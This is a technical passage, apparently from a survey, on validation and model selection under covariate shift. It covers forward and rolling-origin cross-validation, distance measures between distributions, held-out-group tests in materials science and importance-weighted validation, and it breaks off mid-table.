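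But the theory may have helped because the statistical model has the wrong shape outside the range, which more source data won't fix. In that case, keeping the theory's weight at one half would require raising $\lambda$ to 600, in proportion to the sample size. An objective that averaged the losses would make this adjustment automatically.

The near points also influence the fit more than their number suggests, because they lie at one end of the range. For a straight line with evenly spread inputs, adding a sixth fold to five increases the sample by 20% but the information about the slope by 73%. The least-squares estimate can therefore change noticeably when the model is refit, and no near-target data remain to check the new estimate.

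### The auction simulations

Mao and Zheng tested the regularized model on first-price auctions, in which each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. The task was to predict the average winning bid from the number of bidders. They trained on auctions with 5 to 30 bidders, chose $\lambda$ by forward cross-validation, and tested on auctions with up to 50.

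Auction theory gives a simple answer when bidders are rational and the object's value to each of them is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. With $n$ bidders, each bids a fraction $(n-1)/n$ of their value. The highest of the $n$ values averages $n/(n+1)$, so the expected winning bid is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The exact curve rises from 0.67 with 5 bidders to 0.94 with 30, and then only to 0.96 with 50. A quadratic fitted to the curve between 5 and 30 bidders has a typical error of about 0.01 in that range. But the quadratic peaks at about 25 bidders and then falls to 0.60 at 50.

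Regularization does not automatically fix this, because no quadratic can reproduce the theoretical curve exactly. If the analyst computes $\beta^M$ by fitting a quadratic to the theory only between 5 and 30 bidders, even an enormous $\lambda$ leads to the same prediction of 0.60. But the theory gives predictions for any number of bidders, so the analyst can fit the quadratic to it from 5 to 50 bidders. The quadratic then predicts 0.94 at 50 bidders.

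The companion paper uses a nearly identical simulation with three experiments. In the first, the economic model is correct. In the second, the bidders are rational but their values follow a different distribution, concentrated at the lower end. In the third, each bid is the rational bid multiplied by a random factor, so the economic model is wrong about behaviour. Mao and Zheng's squared errors outside the training range were:

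| Experiment | Statistical model | Regularized model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118.9 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 595.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 18.6 | 817.8 |

Their table gives no units. If the scale is $10^{-4}$, as in the companion paper, the typical error fell from 0.11 to 0.005 in the first experiment and from 0.24 to 0.04 in the second.

In the third experiment, the regularized model's error was 817.8, which is 44 times the statistical model's. This contradicts Mao and Zheng's summary of the results, which favours the regularized model. Almost all of the regularized model's error is variance, which is odd because pulling estimates towards a fixed theory normally reduces variance. A misprint that swapped the two models' figures would explain this. It would also fit the companion paper's third experiment, where the statistical model did worst outside the range, with an error of 1,246 against 602 for the economic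 model.

Another possible explanation is that forward cross-validation chose very different values of $\lambda$ from one simulated sample to the next. This could add variance, but probably not enough. In the weighted-average case, every prediction lies between the statistical model's and the theory's. If the statistical model's error is only 18.6, a variance near 800 requires the theory's squared error to exceed roughly 2,300. A misprint therefore seems more likely, though the published figures show two large gains and one large loss. In Mao and Zheng's study of firms entering and leaving markets, the results of the third experiment also conflict with the paper's description of them.

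### What the simulations leave untested

Even the two large gains provide little evidence about forward cross-validation itself, because they compare a model that uses economic theory with one that does not. A direct test would choose $\lambda$ for the same regularized model twice, once by forward and once by ordinary cross-validation. Mao and Zheng did not do this in any of their three applications. They used forward cross-validation for the auctions, a rolling window for market entry and exit, and ordinary cross-validation for a demand curve.

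Results in the companion paper suggest that much of the gain could come from the theory alone. One of its methods, stacking, regresses the outcome on the predictions of the statistical and economic models, with weights chosen by ordinary cross-validation, so it needs no validation data near the target. Outside the training range, stacking had a lower error than the statistical model in all three auction experiments (123 against 871, 139 against 326, and 461 against 1,246).

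Another method in *Ensemble Learning with Statistical and Structural Models* shows how judging models on source data can fail. It weights the two models by how well each satisfies its own statistical conditions on the source sample. In the second experiment, the quadratic fitted that sample much better, so it got most of the weight. The method's error outside the range was 325, almost the same as the quadratic's 326.

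Stacking did better on the same data because it can add a constant to the combined prediction. The economic model in that experiment was off by a nearly constant amount, about 0.36 inside the range and 0.35 outside, so a constant can correct most of the error and keep the useful shape of the curve. So how an analyst combines theory with data can matter as much as the choice of validation points. Garcia and Naets's experiments test the effect of the split more directly, because they compared leave-boundary-out with a typical split for the same regression methods.

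### Rolling origins in time series

Forecasters have long used a related procedure, rolling-origin validation, for data ordered in time. The analyst fits a model to the observations up to some date, called the origin, and predicts the next $h$ observations. The analyst then moves the origin forward, repeats the exercise, and averages the errors from all the rounds. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) identifies a 1972 paper by Armstrong and Grohman as one of the first to describe it.

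As the origin moves, the training data can either accumulate, which gives an expanding window, or keep a fixed length by dropping the oldest observations. According to *The cost of ensembling* (2025), most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026), which includes a case study of COVID-19 in Ontario, uses 12 expanding training windows, each followed by a 12-week validation block. The paper uses the same procedure to choose settings for the machine-learning models and for ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models.

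Rolling-origin validation tests the model on a series of blocks, each later than its training data, whereas forward cross-validation uses the same near-target points in every round. Most of the rolling-origin blocks then become training data for later rounds. Rolling-origin validation therefore provides several separate tests of extrapolation, each with fresh noise, but its earlier blocks are further from the period the analyst wants to forecast.

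Forecasters also have a reason to respect time order that is unrelated to covariate shift. Neighbouring observations in a time series tend to be related, as the review *Forecasting* (2020) points out, and random folds can let a model use the future to predict the past. However, *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) cites earlier work in which ordinary K-fold cross-validation estimated performance better in some scenarios than a test on the end of the series. For stationary series, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, it cites a recommendation to use K-fold cross-validation with unbroken blocks of time as the folds. When the future resembles the past, an analyst has less to gain from focusing on the latest data.

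Some datasets shift over time and in other ways at once. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, uses the year 2018 for validation when the task is to extrapolate in time. For extrapolation to new places or temperatures, it holds out 20 randomly chosen measurement sites, about a tenth of the total. The paper states that the validation set should resemble the target, leave enough data for training and depend little on the training data. Random sites serve the last two aims, but they are not a near-target validation set when the shift is in temperature.

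### Holding out the finest simulation

In computer simulation, the direction of extrapolation can be towards finer resolution. A coarse run of a physics code is cheap and biased, while a fine one may be too expensive to run at all. Moran, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Extrapolative Emulation of Spatially Gridded Simulation Data*, predict the fine result from a series of coarser ones. They model the value at each pixel as a curve that levels off as the resolution $r$ increases:

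$$f(r) = f_{\min} + \frac{B}{k}\big(1-e^{-kr}\big).$$

The rate $k$ determines how soon the curve levels off, and it may be hard to estimate from coarse runs. With $f_{\min}=0$ and $B=1$, the curves for $k=1$ and $k=0.5$ differ by only 0.009 at $r=0.2$, by 0.033 at $r=0.4$ and by 0.155 at full resolution, $r=1$. An analyst with runs up to $r=0.4$ can therefore distinguish them more easily by holding out the finest run than by holding out a coarser one.

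Moran and colleagues call this hold-next-out cross-validation. It sets two penalties, one on differences between neighbouring pixels and one on very small values of $k$. For each pair of penalties on a grid, the analyst fits the curves to all but the finest available run and computes the squared error on that run. Among the pairs whose error is within 0.1% of the lowest, the analyst picks the one whose penalties are closest to equal. The analyst then refits the curves to all the runs, as in forward cross-validation.

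Here the validation set contains only the near-target data, with no coarse run held out as well. Models are therefore judged only on extrapolation, but typically on a single run. Holding out data this way also leaves less for fitting. Moran and colleagues' radiation code example has only five runs, so holding out the finest would leave four. They describe hold-next-out selection as part of a faster alternative to their main Bayesian method and report no results for it.

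## Measuring how far one set of inputs is from another

Forward cross-validation needs a rule for deciding which part of a sample is closer to the target. Mao and Zheng use the Hausdorff distance, but there are several others, and different distances can rank the same two parts in opposite orders. For choosing between models, the most useful distance is one that bounds how much a candidate's risk can change between the validation data and the target.

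### From distance to risk

Let $r_f(x)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ at input $x$. Under covariate shift, this function is the same for the validation data and the target. Suppose that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance:

$$|r_f(x) - r_f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition and $L$ the Lipschitz constant.

Now pair each validation input $x_V$ with a target input $x_T$. Any pairing $\pi$ will do, as long as the $x_V$ follow the validation distribution $P_V$ and the $x_T$ follow the target distribution $P_T$. The difference between the two risks is the average difference within pairs, so

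$$|R_T(f) - R_V(f)| = \big|\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_f(x_T) - r_f(x_V)]\big| \le L\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\|x_T - x_V\|.$$

This holds for every pairing, so the analyst can use the one with the smallest average distance. That smallest average is the Wasserstein distance,

$$W(P_V, P_T) = \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\|x_T - x_V\|,$$

and the bound becomes $|R_T(f) - R_V(f)| \le L\,W(P_V, P_T)$. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, describe $W$ as the minimum expected cost of transporting material from one distribution to the other. They also cite the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which implies that the bound is the best possible for an analyst who knows only $L$: some function with that constant reaches it.

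A limit on the selection error follows. Let $\hat f$ be the candidate with the lowest validation risk and $f^*$ the one with the lowest target risk. Each candidate's risk can move by at most $LW$, and $\hat f$ does at least as well as $f^*$ in validation, so

$$R_T(\hat f) - R_T(f^*) \le 2LW(P_V, P_T).$$

If the validation sample is small, sampling error adds to this.

A tighter bound uses the difference $r_{\hat f}(x) - r_{f^*}(x)$. If this difference changes by at most $D$ per unit of distance between inputs, the selection error is at most $DW$. Outcome noise cancels here too, even if some inputs have noisier outcomes than others.

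In the polynomial example, validating at $x = 1$ selects the cubic, whose expected squared error at the target, $x = 1.5$, is 1.85 higher than the line's. The distance between the two points is 0.5. Between them, the cubic's expected error rises by up to 14.7 per unit, and the gap between its expected error and the line's rises by up to 10.7 per unit. The two bounds are therefore 14.7 and 5.4. Both are valid, but even the tighter one is almost three times the actual difference.

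### Flexible models have larger constants

For a fitted model with squared error, let $e(x)$ be the difference between the prediction and the true average outcome. If the noise is constant, the slope of $r_f(x)$ is $2e(x)e'(x)$. Both $e(x)$ and $e'(x)$ tend to be large for a flexible model outside its training range. The error of a degree-$d$ polynomial can grow like $x^d$, so its squared error can grow like $x^{2d}$. Between $x = 1.2$ and $x = 1.5$, the straight line's expected error rises by an average of 2.8 per unit and the cubic's by 8.4.

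A single $L$ for all the candidates must therefore be large enough for the least stable one. With separate constants, the analyst could rank the candidates by $R_V(f) + L_f W$, which would penalize those whose errors grow fastest. But $L_f$ is hard to estimate because it depends on losses in the gap between the validation data and the target, where there are no labels.

Labelled data at several distances give a rough estimate of how performance changes with distance. *CaliPPer* (2026), a method for assessing models that predict molecular binding, sorts test points into equal-sized bins by distance from the training data. It fits a line to performance against distance and uses the slope to measure a model's fragility. But a slope measured close to the training data can be too small. For example, the cubic's expected error rises by 2.4 per unit between 1 and 1.2, less than a third of its rate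 further out.

There may be no finite constant. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, give an example with training data spread evenly over $[0,1]$ and two hypotheses. One has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has zero loss for inputs below 1 but a very large loss for inputs from 1 to 2. Choosing by source risk always selects the second hypothesis, although a tiny shift to the right could make it far worse. Lee and Raginsky instead minimize the worst risk over all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training data, which can rule out such a hypothesis without any labels for inputs beyond 1.

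Squared error also has no finite constant over an unlimited range, because it gets steeper as errors grow. Lee and Raginsky prove a version of the bound for squared error when outcomes and predictions are bounded and the prediction function is smooth enough.

Shen and colleagues put the condition on the predictions instead of the loss, which is easier to check. For classifiers whose output changes by at most $K$ per unit, they prove that

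$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + 2KW(P_S, P_T) + \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one classifier in the class achieves. Calculating $\lambda$ requires target labels, so some of the uncertainty about the unlabelled region remains.

### One example, several distances

Suppose the labelled inputs lie evenly between 0 and 6 and the target inputs lie evenly between 6 and 8. The analyst splits the labelled data into a far part, $[0,5]$, and a near part, $[5,6]$. The common measures give these distances from the target:

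| Measure | Far part | Near part |
|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 6 | 2 |
| Mahalanobis, using the spread of all labelled inputs | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Wasserstein | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, kernel width 2 | 1.13 | 0.65 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, kernel width 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | infinite | infinite |
| Classifier-based divergence | 2 | 2 |

**Hausdorff distance.** For two sets $A$ and $B$, find the point in either set that is furthest from its nearest neighbour in the other. The Hausdorff distance is the length of that gap:

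$$d_{\mathrm{Haus}}(A,B) = \max\Big\{\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\|a-b\|,\; \max_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\|a-b\|\Big\}.$$

For the far part, the furthest point is 0, which is 6 units from the target. For the near part, the furthest point is the target's upper end, 8, which is 2 units from the nearest labelled input.

The Hausdorff distance can be computed from the two sets and a distance between points, without densities. But a single point can determine the result. If one of 100 inputs in the near part is a stray value at −20, that part's Hausdorff distance from the target rises from 2 to 26, and it appears much further from the target than the far part.

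Mao and Zheng's condition is also easy to meet, because it requires only that the near part have the smaller Hausdorff distance to the target. A "near" part covering $[1,6]$, at distance 5, would pass against a far part covering $[0,5]$, at distance 6, even though the two overlap on $[1,5]$. An analyst who wants a gap between training and validation data has to impose it separately.

**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures the gap between two means relative to the spread of the data:

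$$d_{\mathrm{Mah}} = \sqrt{(\mu_T - \mu_V)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_T - \mu_V)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how the inputs vary together. It adjusts for units and correlations and is easy to compute. It ignores everything about the two distributions except their means, so a target with the same mean as the source but ten times the spread has a distance of zero.

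Two parts can be compared only if the same $\Sigma$ is used for both. With the standard deviation of all the labelled inputs, 1.73, the near part is closer. With each part's own standard deviation, the distances become 3.1 for the far part and 5.2 for the near part, which is so narrow that dividing by its small standard deviation makes it seem farther.

**Wasserstein distance.** In this example all the labelled data must move right to reach the target, so the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the means. The stray point at −20 raises the near part's distance only from 1.5 to about 1.76, because it has a hundredth of the weight.

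The risk bound is therefore $1.5L$ for validation on the near part. For random validation it is $4L$, since the mean of all the labelled inputs is 3 and the target mean is 7. A forward cross-validation score that gives the near part half the weight has a bound of $3L$. Keeping far points in the validation set makes the bound larger.

A related measure averages the distance from each target point to its nearest labelled point. It gives 2 for the far part and 1 for the near part. *Discrepancy-Based Active Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2021) shows that this measure gives a tighter bound than the Wasserstein distance when a model fits every labelled point exactly and both the model and the true function are Lipschitz. The measure ignores how many labelled points lie near the target, so a single lucky or mislabelled point can have a large effect.

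**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two points, for example $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2s^2)$ with width $s$. MMD compares the average similarity within each distribution to the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x_V,x_V') + \mathbb{E}\,k(x_T,x_T') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x_V,x_T).$$

Equivalently, the kernel maps each point to a long list of features, and MMD is the distance between the two distributions' average features. *Clustering-Based Validation Splits for Model Selection under Domain Shift* (Napoli and White, 2024) chooses splits that maximize this distance and cites a bound on risk that uses MMD in place of $LW$. The bound assumes that the kernel suits the models and the data.

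The width can change which part MMD ranks as closer. At width 2, MMD ranks the two parts correctly, and the stray point at −20 barely affects it. At width 0.1, almost every labelled input has a similarity of zero to almost every target input, so MMD barely depends on how far away either part is. It depends mainly on how tightly each part clusters, and it ranks the near part as further away because that part is narrower.

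### Measures based on telling the sets apart

Some measures compare the densities of the two distributions at each input. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_V) = \int p_T(x)\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_V(x)}\,dx.$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is useful when the target distribution lies within the support of the source. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions. In the toy problem of Sugiyama and colleagues, where both are normal, the divergence of the target from the source is 2.3, and the divergence of the source from the target is 8.8. In the first case, the ratio inside the logarithm is the target density divided by the source density. This ratio is the importance weight, which also determines the effective number of source points after reweighting.

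In the interval example, neither part has any density between 6 and 8, so the ratio and the divergence are infinite for both. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, reaches its maximum of 1 for both. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) connects these measures to the Wasserstein bound. If every pair of different inputs counts as one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance. For a loss between 0 and $M$, the gap between the two risks is then at most

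$$M\sqrt{\min\big\{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL},\; 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}\big\}}.$$

When the divergence is infinite, this equals $M$, which the analyst already knew. The calculation does not account for how far apart the inputs are, which is the information needed for extrapolation.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had two other objections to total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it covers every possible event, including ones that have nothing to do with a classifier's errors. They considered only events that a given class of classifiers, $\mathcal H$, can pick out:

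$$d_{\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T) = 2\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\big|P_S(h(x)=1) - P_T(h(x)=1)\big|.$$

The analyst can estimate this distance without any outcomes by labeling every source input 0 and every target input 1, then training a classifier to predict the label. With equal numbers from each domain and classification error $\varepsilon$, the estimate is $2(1-2\varepsilon)$. It is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance, with an error of one half, and 2 when it separates the domains perfectly. The error should be measured on inputs held out of training, because a flexible classifier can separate almost any two small samples by memorizing them.

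To bound a model's target error, Ben-David and colleagues used a larger class, $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$, which contains the regions where two classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. Let $h^*$ be the classifier with the smallest combined source and target error, and $\lambda$ that combined error. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. That rate differs from the source rate by at most half the divergence, and the source rate is at most the sum of the two classifiers' source errors. Therefore

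$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(P_S,P_T) + \lambda.$$

The same argument works with a validation distribution in place of the source. The last two terms are the same for every candidate, so they do not affect which candidate ranks first. The bound limits how bad the chosen candidate can be, but only if $\lambda$ is small. $\lambda$ can be large even when the two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable, because there may be no candidate that does well on both.

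The bound's numerical value is hard to use. When the divergence is estimated from samples, Ben-David and colleagues add a term for sampling error. In their test on Amazon product reviews, with 1,600 word features and at least 5,000 unlabelled reviews per product type, that term would be close to 10, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The divergence was still useful for comparing domains. They used a linear classifier to estimate how far reviews of other products were from reviews of clothing, and classifiers trained on the more distant product types did worse on clothing reviews.

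In the interval example, the method fails for the same reason as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A cut-off at 6 separates the target perfectly from both parts, so both have the maximum distance of 2. Restricting the classifiers further can help if they can then no longer separate the domains completely. *ODD* (2025), which estimates a model's performance after a shift, also notes that a narrower class of classifiers is expected to lower the resulting error bound.

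For similar reasons, a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution is a poor guide to closeness. With enough data, it will detect differences too small to matter. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) argues for testing how close the distributions are instead, and points out that models trained on the ImageNet photograph collection can do well on another, Pascal VOC.

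### Many inputs

With several inputs, the analyst has to decide how much a unit of one counts relative to a unit of another. Measuring price in cents instead of dollars multiplies its contribution to the distance by 100, which can change both the Hausdorff and the Wasserstein rankings. Dividing each input by its standard deviation removes the effect of units but assumes that one standard deviation matters equally for every input.

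The risk bound suggests a better scale. If the expected loss changes by at most $L_j$ per unit of input $j$, then

$$|R_T(f) - R_V(f)| \le \min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_j L_j\,|x_{T,j} - x_{V,j}|.$$

An input that does not affect the loss has $L_j = 0$ and adds nothing to the distance. An input that barely varied in the source may have a large $L_j$, but the source data contain little evidence about that value. In the two-input ridge example, $x_2$ was always zero in the source, so the source covariance matrix has no inverse and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

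Irrelevant inputs can hide a real difference in distance. If we add 100 independent inputs to the interval example, each with variance 1 and the same distribution everywhere, the true Wasserstein distances remain 4.5 and 1.5, because the best pairing matches the added inputs exactly. But in a finite sample, no two points match on all 100. The typical (root-mean-square) distance from a labelled point to a target point rises from 4.8 to 14.9 for the far part and from 1.6 to 14.2 for the near part, so the far part goes from being three times as far from the target as the near part to being only 5% farther.

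The error of a Wasserstein estimate from $n$ points in $d$ dimensions can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is above 2. With ten input variables, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many points.

MMD avoids this slow rate, but its kernel width needs more care as the number of features grows. Napoli and White used the kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|^2)$ with $\gamma = 1$ and later judged this value inappropriate, especially in high dimensions. They suggest dividing $\gamma$ by the number of features. With 512 independent features of variance 1, two random points have an average squared distance of 1,024. The kernel value at that distance is about $e^{-1024}$, effectively zero, with $\gamma = 1$ and about 0.14 with $\gamma = 1/512$.

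### Raw inputs or a learned representation

For images, text or sound, the distance between raw inputs is a poor measure of how much their content differs. Moving a photograph a few pixels to the left changes almost every pixel value but not the object in it. Napoli and White therefore measure MMD between the features that a neural network computes just before its final prediction. These features are the most closely related to the network's output, so a large distance indicates a shift that the model has not learned to filter out.

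However, a network learns its features from the source data, so it may discard an input that did not help there, even if that input matters in the target. In the ridge example, a network trained on the source data could discard $x_2$ altogether, and the distance between its features would then miss the shift that causes the error. Each candidate network also has its own features, so an analyst who wants the same split for all of them needs one fixed representation.

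How well distance predicts error varies a lot between studies:

- *TabMF* (2026) learns a representation of whole tables of data. Across nine tasks with a known shift, the rank correlation between distance and the published loss of accuracy was 0.93 for one version and 0.92 for another. The paper cautions against reading much into small differences between methods, given only nine tasks.
- *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied the classifier-based measure to the internal features of image models and found a correlation above 0.9 with their errors on new domains.
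- *MIST* (2025), a neural network that estimates the statistical dependence between variables, used the average distance to the ten nearest training datasets. The rank correlation was about 0.68 with squared error but only −0.32 with how often the network's confidence intervals contained the truth.
- *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tested models that imitate climate simulations. It used energy distance, a relative of MMD built from average distances between points. Correlations with the growth in error ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, depending on the season, region or type of variable.

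These correlations concern how much performance falls, so they bear on forecasting a model's accuracy more than on choosing a model.

### Held-out groups that are not far away

A common shortcut is to hold out a whole category and assume that it lies outside the training distribution. Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested this assumption on more than 700 tasks in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024; published in *Communications Materials* in 2025). In each task, they removed one group of materials from the training data and used it as the test set. Each group consisted of all materials that contain a given element, contain any element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or have a given type of crystal symmetry.

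The data came from three databases of computed material properties, with about 76,000, 146,000 and a million entries. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Li and colleagues compared five types of model: two based on decision trees, a neural network using electron density, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, and a language model that takes descriptions of crystals as input.

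Most of the tasks were easy. When a single element was missing from the training data of the mid-sized database, ALIGNN scored an $R^2$ above 0.95 for 85% of elements, and boosted trees did so for 68%. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.) The main failures were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. When a type of crystal symmetry was missing, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on all the finest-grained groups.

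To find out why, Li and colleagues projected each model's representation of the materials onto a plane and estimated the density of training data around each test point. They counted a test point as inside the training domain if the density exceeded a threshold.

| Group left out | Share of test data inside the training domain |
|---|---|
| Any element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
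| Materials with five or more elements | 92% |
| Magnesium | 76% |
| Oxygen | 13% |
| Hydrogen | 13% |

In the oxygen task, ALIGNN's $R^2$ was above 0.9 for the few compounds inside the domain and close to 0 for the rest. Most of the tests that looked like extrapolation were therefore interpolation between similar materials.

Whether a new element lies inside the domain depends on how the model represents it. ALIGNN and the tree models represent an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its position in the periodic table, so an element missing from the training data can fall between elements that are in it. The language model treats each element's symbol as a separate piece of text. It was the worst of the five models in most of the tasks with a missing element, despite an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 on random test data.

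The coverage measure is approximate. A flat projection distorts distances, the threshold is a matter of judgement, and for the neural networks the representation comes from the model being tested. Average error tended to fall as density rose, but density was only loosely related to the error on individual materials.

The results still matter for choosing a validation set, because the ranking of the models depended on coverage. In the crystal-symmetry tasks, where most test data resembled the training data, the models ranked in nearly the same order as on random test data. In the hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen tasks, the random forest was the best or second best of the models compared, although it had the largest error of all five on random test data from the same database.

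The best training time changed too. With fluorine left out, the boosted trees' error on fluorine compounds fell for the first 20 rounds of training and then rose, while their error on random test data kept falling. Choosing the training time by random validation would therefore have led to training for too long. Holding out magnesium would probably have led to the same mistake, since most magnesium compounds lie inside the training domain, where error tended to keep falling with more training. Li and colleagues did not make this comparison. They tuned every model on random validation data and used the same settings for all the tasks.

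## Reweighting ordinary validation data towards the target

An analyst who has unlabelled target inputs can keep random validation and change how much each held-out point counts. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, multiplies each validation loss by the importance weight $w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)$. If hot days are four times as common in the target as in the source, each hot day in the validation set counts four times. With the same folds as before, the score of a candidate is

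$$\widehat R_{\mathrm{IW}}(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k} w(x)\,\ell\big(y, f_\lambda^{(-k)}(x)\big).$$

The proof that this estimates target risk takes two lines. Let $r_f(x)$ be the expected loss of a fixed model $f$ at input $x$, which covariate shift leaves unchanged. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[w(x)\,\ell(y,f(x))\big] = \int \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,r_f(x)\,p_S(x)\,dx$$
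$$= \int r_f(x)\,p_T(x)\,dx = R_T(f).$$

The source density cancels only if it is positive wherever the target density is. The proof needs no other condition on the loss or the model, so the method also works for classification error and for models without a fixed set of coefficients.

If the source covers only part of the target, the integral runs over that part alone. For example, if 70% of the target lies inside the source support, the average weight is 0.7 instead of 1, and the candidates' errors on the other 30% do not affect the score.

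In the toy regression, weighting brought the chosen settings close to the best available. Sugiyama and colleagues also tried the method on recordings of brain activity, where the task was to tell which of two movements a person was preparing. The training data came from one session and the test data from a later one, when the signals had drifted. Weighted validation gave a lower error than ordinary cross-validation on 3 of 14 datasets and the same error on the other 11. The largest improvement was 1.3 percentage points.

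### Estimating the weights

An analyst seldom knows the two densities but can estimate the weights from inputs alone. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each set of inputs and divided one density by the other. This method is simple, but the weights can be badly wrong if the inputs are far from normally distributed.

Another way is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, as in the classifier-based divergence. Pool $n_S$ source inputs with $n_T$ target inputs, and let $c(x)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that an input $x$ from the pool belongs to the target. By Bayes' rule,

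$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{n_T\,p_T(x)}{n_S\,p_S(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}.$$

With 1,000 source inputs and 500 target inputs, a source point with $c = 0.8$ gets a weight of 8, and one with $c = 0.1$ gets a weight of 0.22. The weight is very sensitive to $c$ when $c$ is close to 1. Raising $c$ from 0.990 to 0.995 doubles the weight, although few classifiers are accurate enough to distinguish those two probabilities.

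### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make the score noisier because a few points dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which equals $n$ when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single point has all the weight.

Suppose the source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has mean $\mu$ and the same variance. The weight is $w(x) = \exp(\mu x - \mu^2/2)$. Its mean under the source is 1 and its mean square is $\exp(\mu^2)$, so in a large sample

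$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} \approx n\,e^{-\mu^2}.$$

For 10,000 source points, this gives:

| Target mean $\mu$ | Weight at the target's centre | Source points beyond the target's centre | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1,587 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 228 | 183 |
| 3 | 90 | 13 or 14 | 1 |

At $\mu = 2$, all 10,000 source points are about as informative as 183 labelled target points. With several independent inputs, $\mu^2$ becomes the sum of the squared shifts. A shift of one standard deviation in each of nine inputs therefore reduces the effective sample size as much as a shift of three standard deviations in one input, from 10,000 points to about one.

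An analyst who computes the effective size from a sample can overestimate it. At $\mu = 3$, the mean square of the weights depends mostly on inputs near 6, which a sample of 10,000 almost never contains. Without them, a typical sample would give an effective size of about 40 instead of 1.

A small effective sample can still be enough when the candidates differ a lot. In the toy regression of Sugiyama and colleagues, the same calculation gives the 150 source points an effective sample size of about 10. Weighted validation still chose well because the worst settings had about five times the target error of the best.

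### Beyond the edge of the source data

When the target inputs lie entirely outside the source support, the true weights cannot distinguish between candidate models. In the interval example, the labelled inputs lie between 0 and 6 and the target inputs between 6 and 8, so every labelled point has a true weight of zero and every candidate scores zero.

Estimated weights can hide this. A classifier with a penalty on its coefficients never predicts a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so it gives every source point a positive weight, usually larger for points nearer the target. The weighted score therefore depends more on points at the edge of the source data, much as near-target validation does.

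The resemblance is limited, because weighting changes how much each held-out point counts but not where the training data lie. With random folds, they still reach the edge. In the polynomial example, even if all the weight were on $x = 1$, the last point of the training range, the analyst would pick the cubic, which does worse than the line at the target. Holding out the edge would make both models extrapolate during validation, which reweighting random folds cannot do.

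The effective sample size is not a reliable check for overlap between source and target. Lawal and colleagues used a classifier to estimate weights for one of their prediction-interval methods. On the concrete data, the effective size was 38 when source and target overlapped and 60 when the target lay entirely outside the source range. On the building data, it was 12 with overlap and 47 without. If a classifier gives all source points the same tiny probability of belonging to the target, their weights are equal and the effective size is the full sample. The average weight is a useful second check because it should be close to 1, but in that case it would be close to 0.

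### A penalty that weighting only partly corrected

Kouw and Loog (2016), in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, tested whether weighting the validation data leads to the right penalty for a linear classifier fitted by ridge regression. They drew 100 labelled source points from two classes, coded −1 and 1, whose inputs were normally distributed around −1 and 1 with variance 1. The target classes had the same centres but a different variance. They allowed penalties from −100 to 500. The figures below are means over 100 repetitions.

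| Variance of each target class | Chosen by random validation | Chosen with the true weights | Best for the target |
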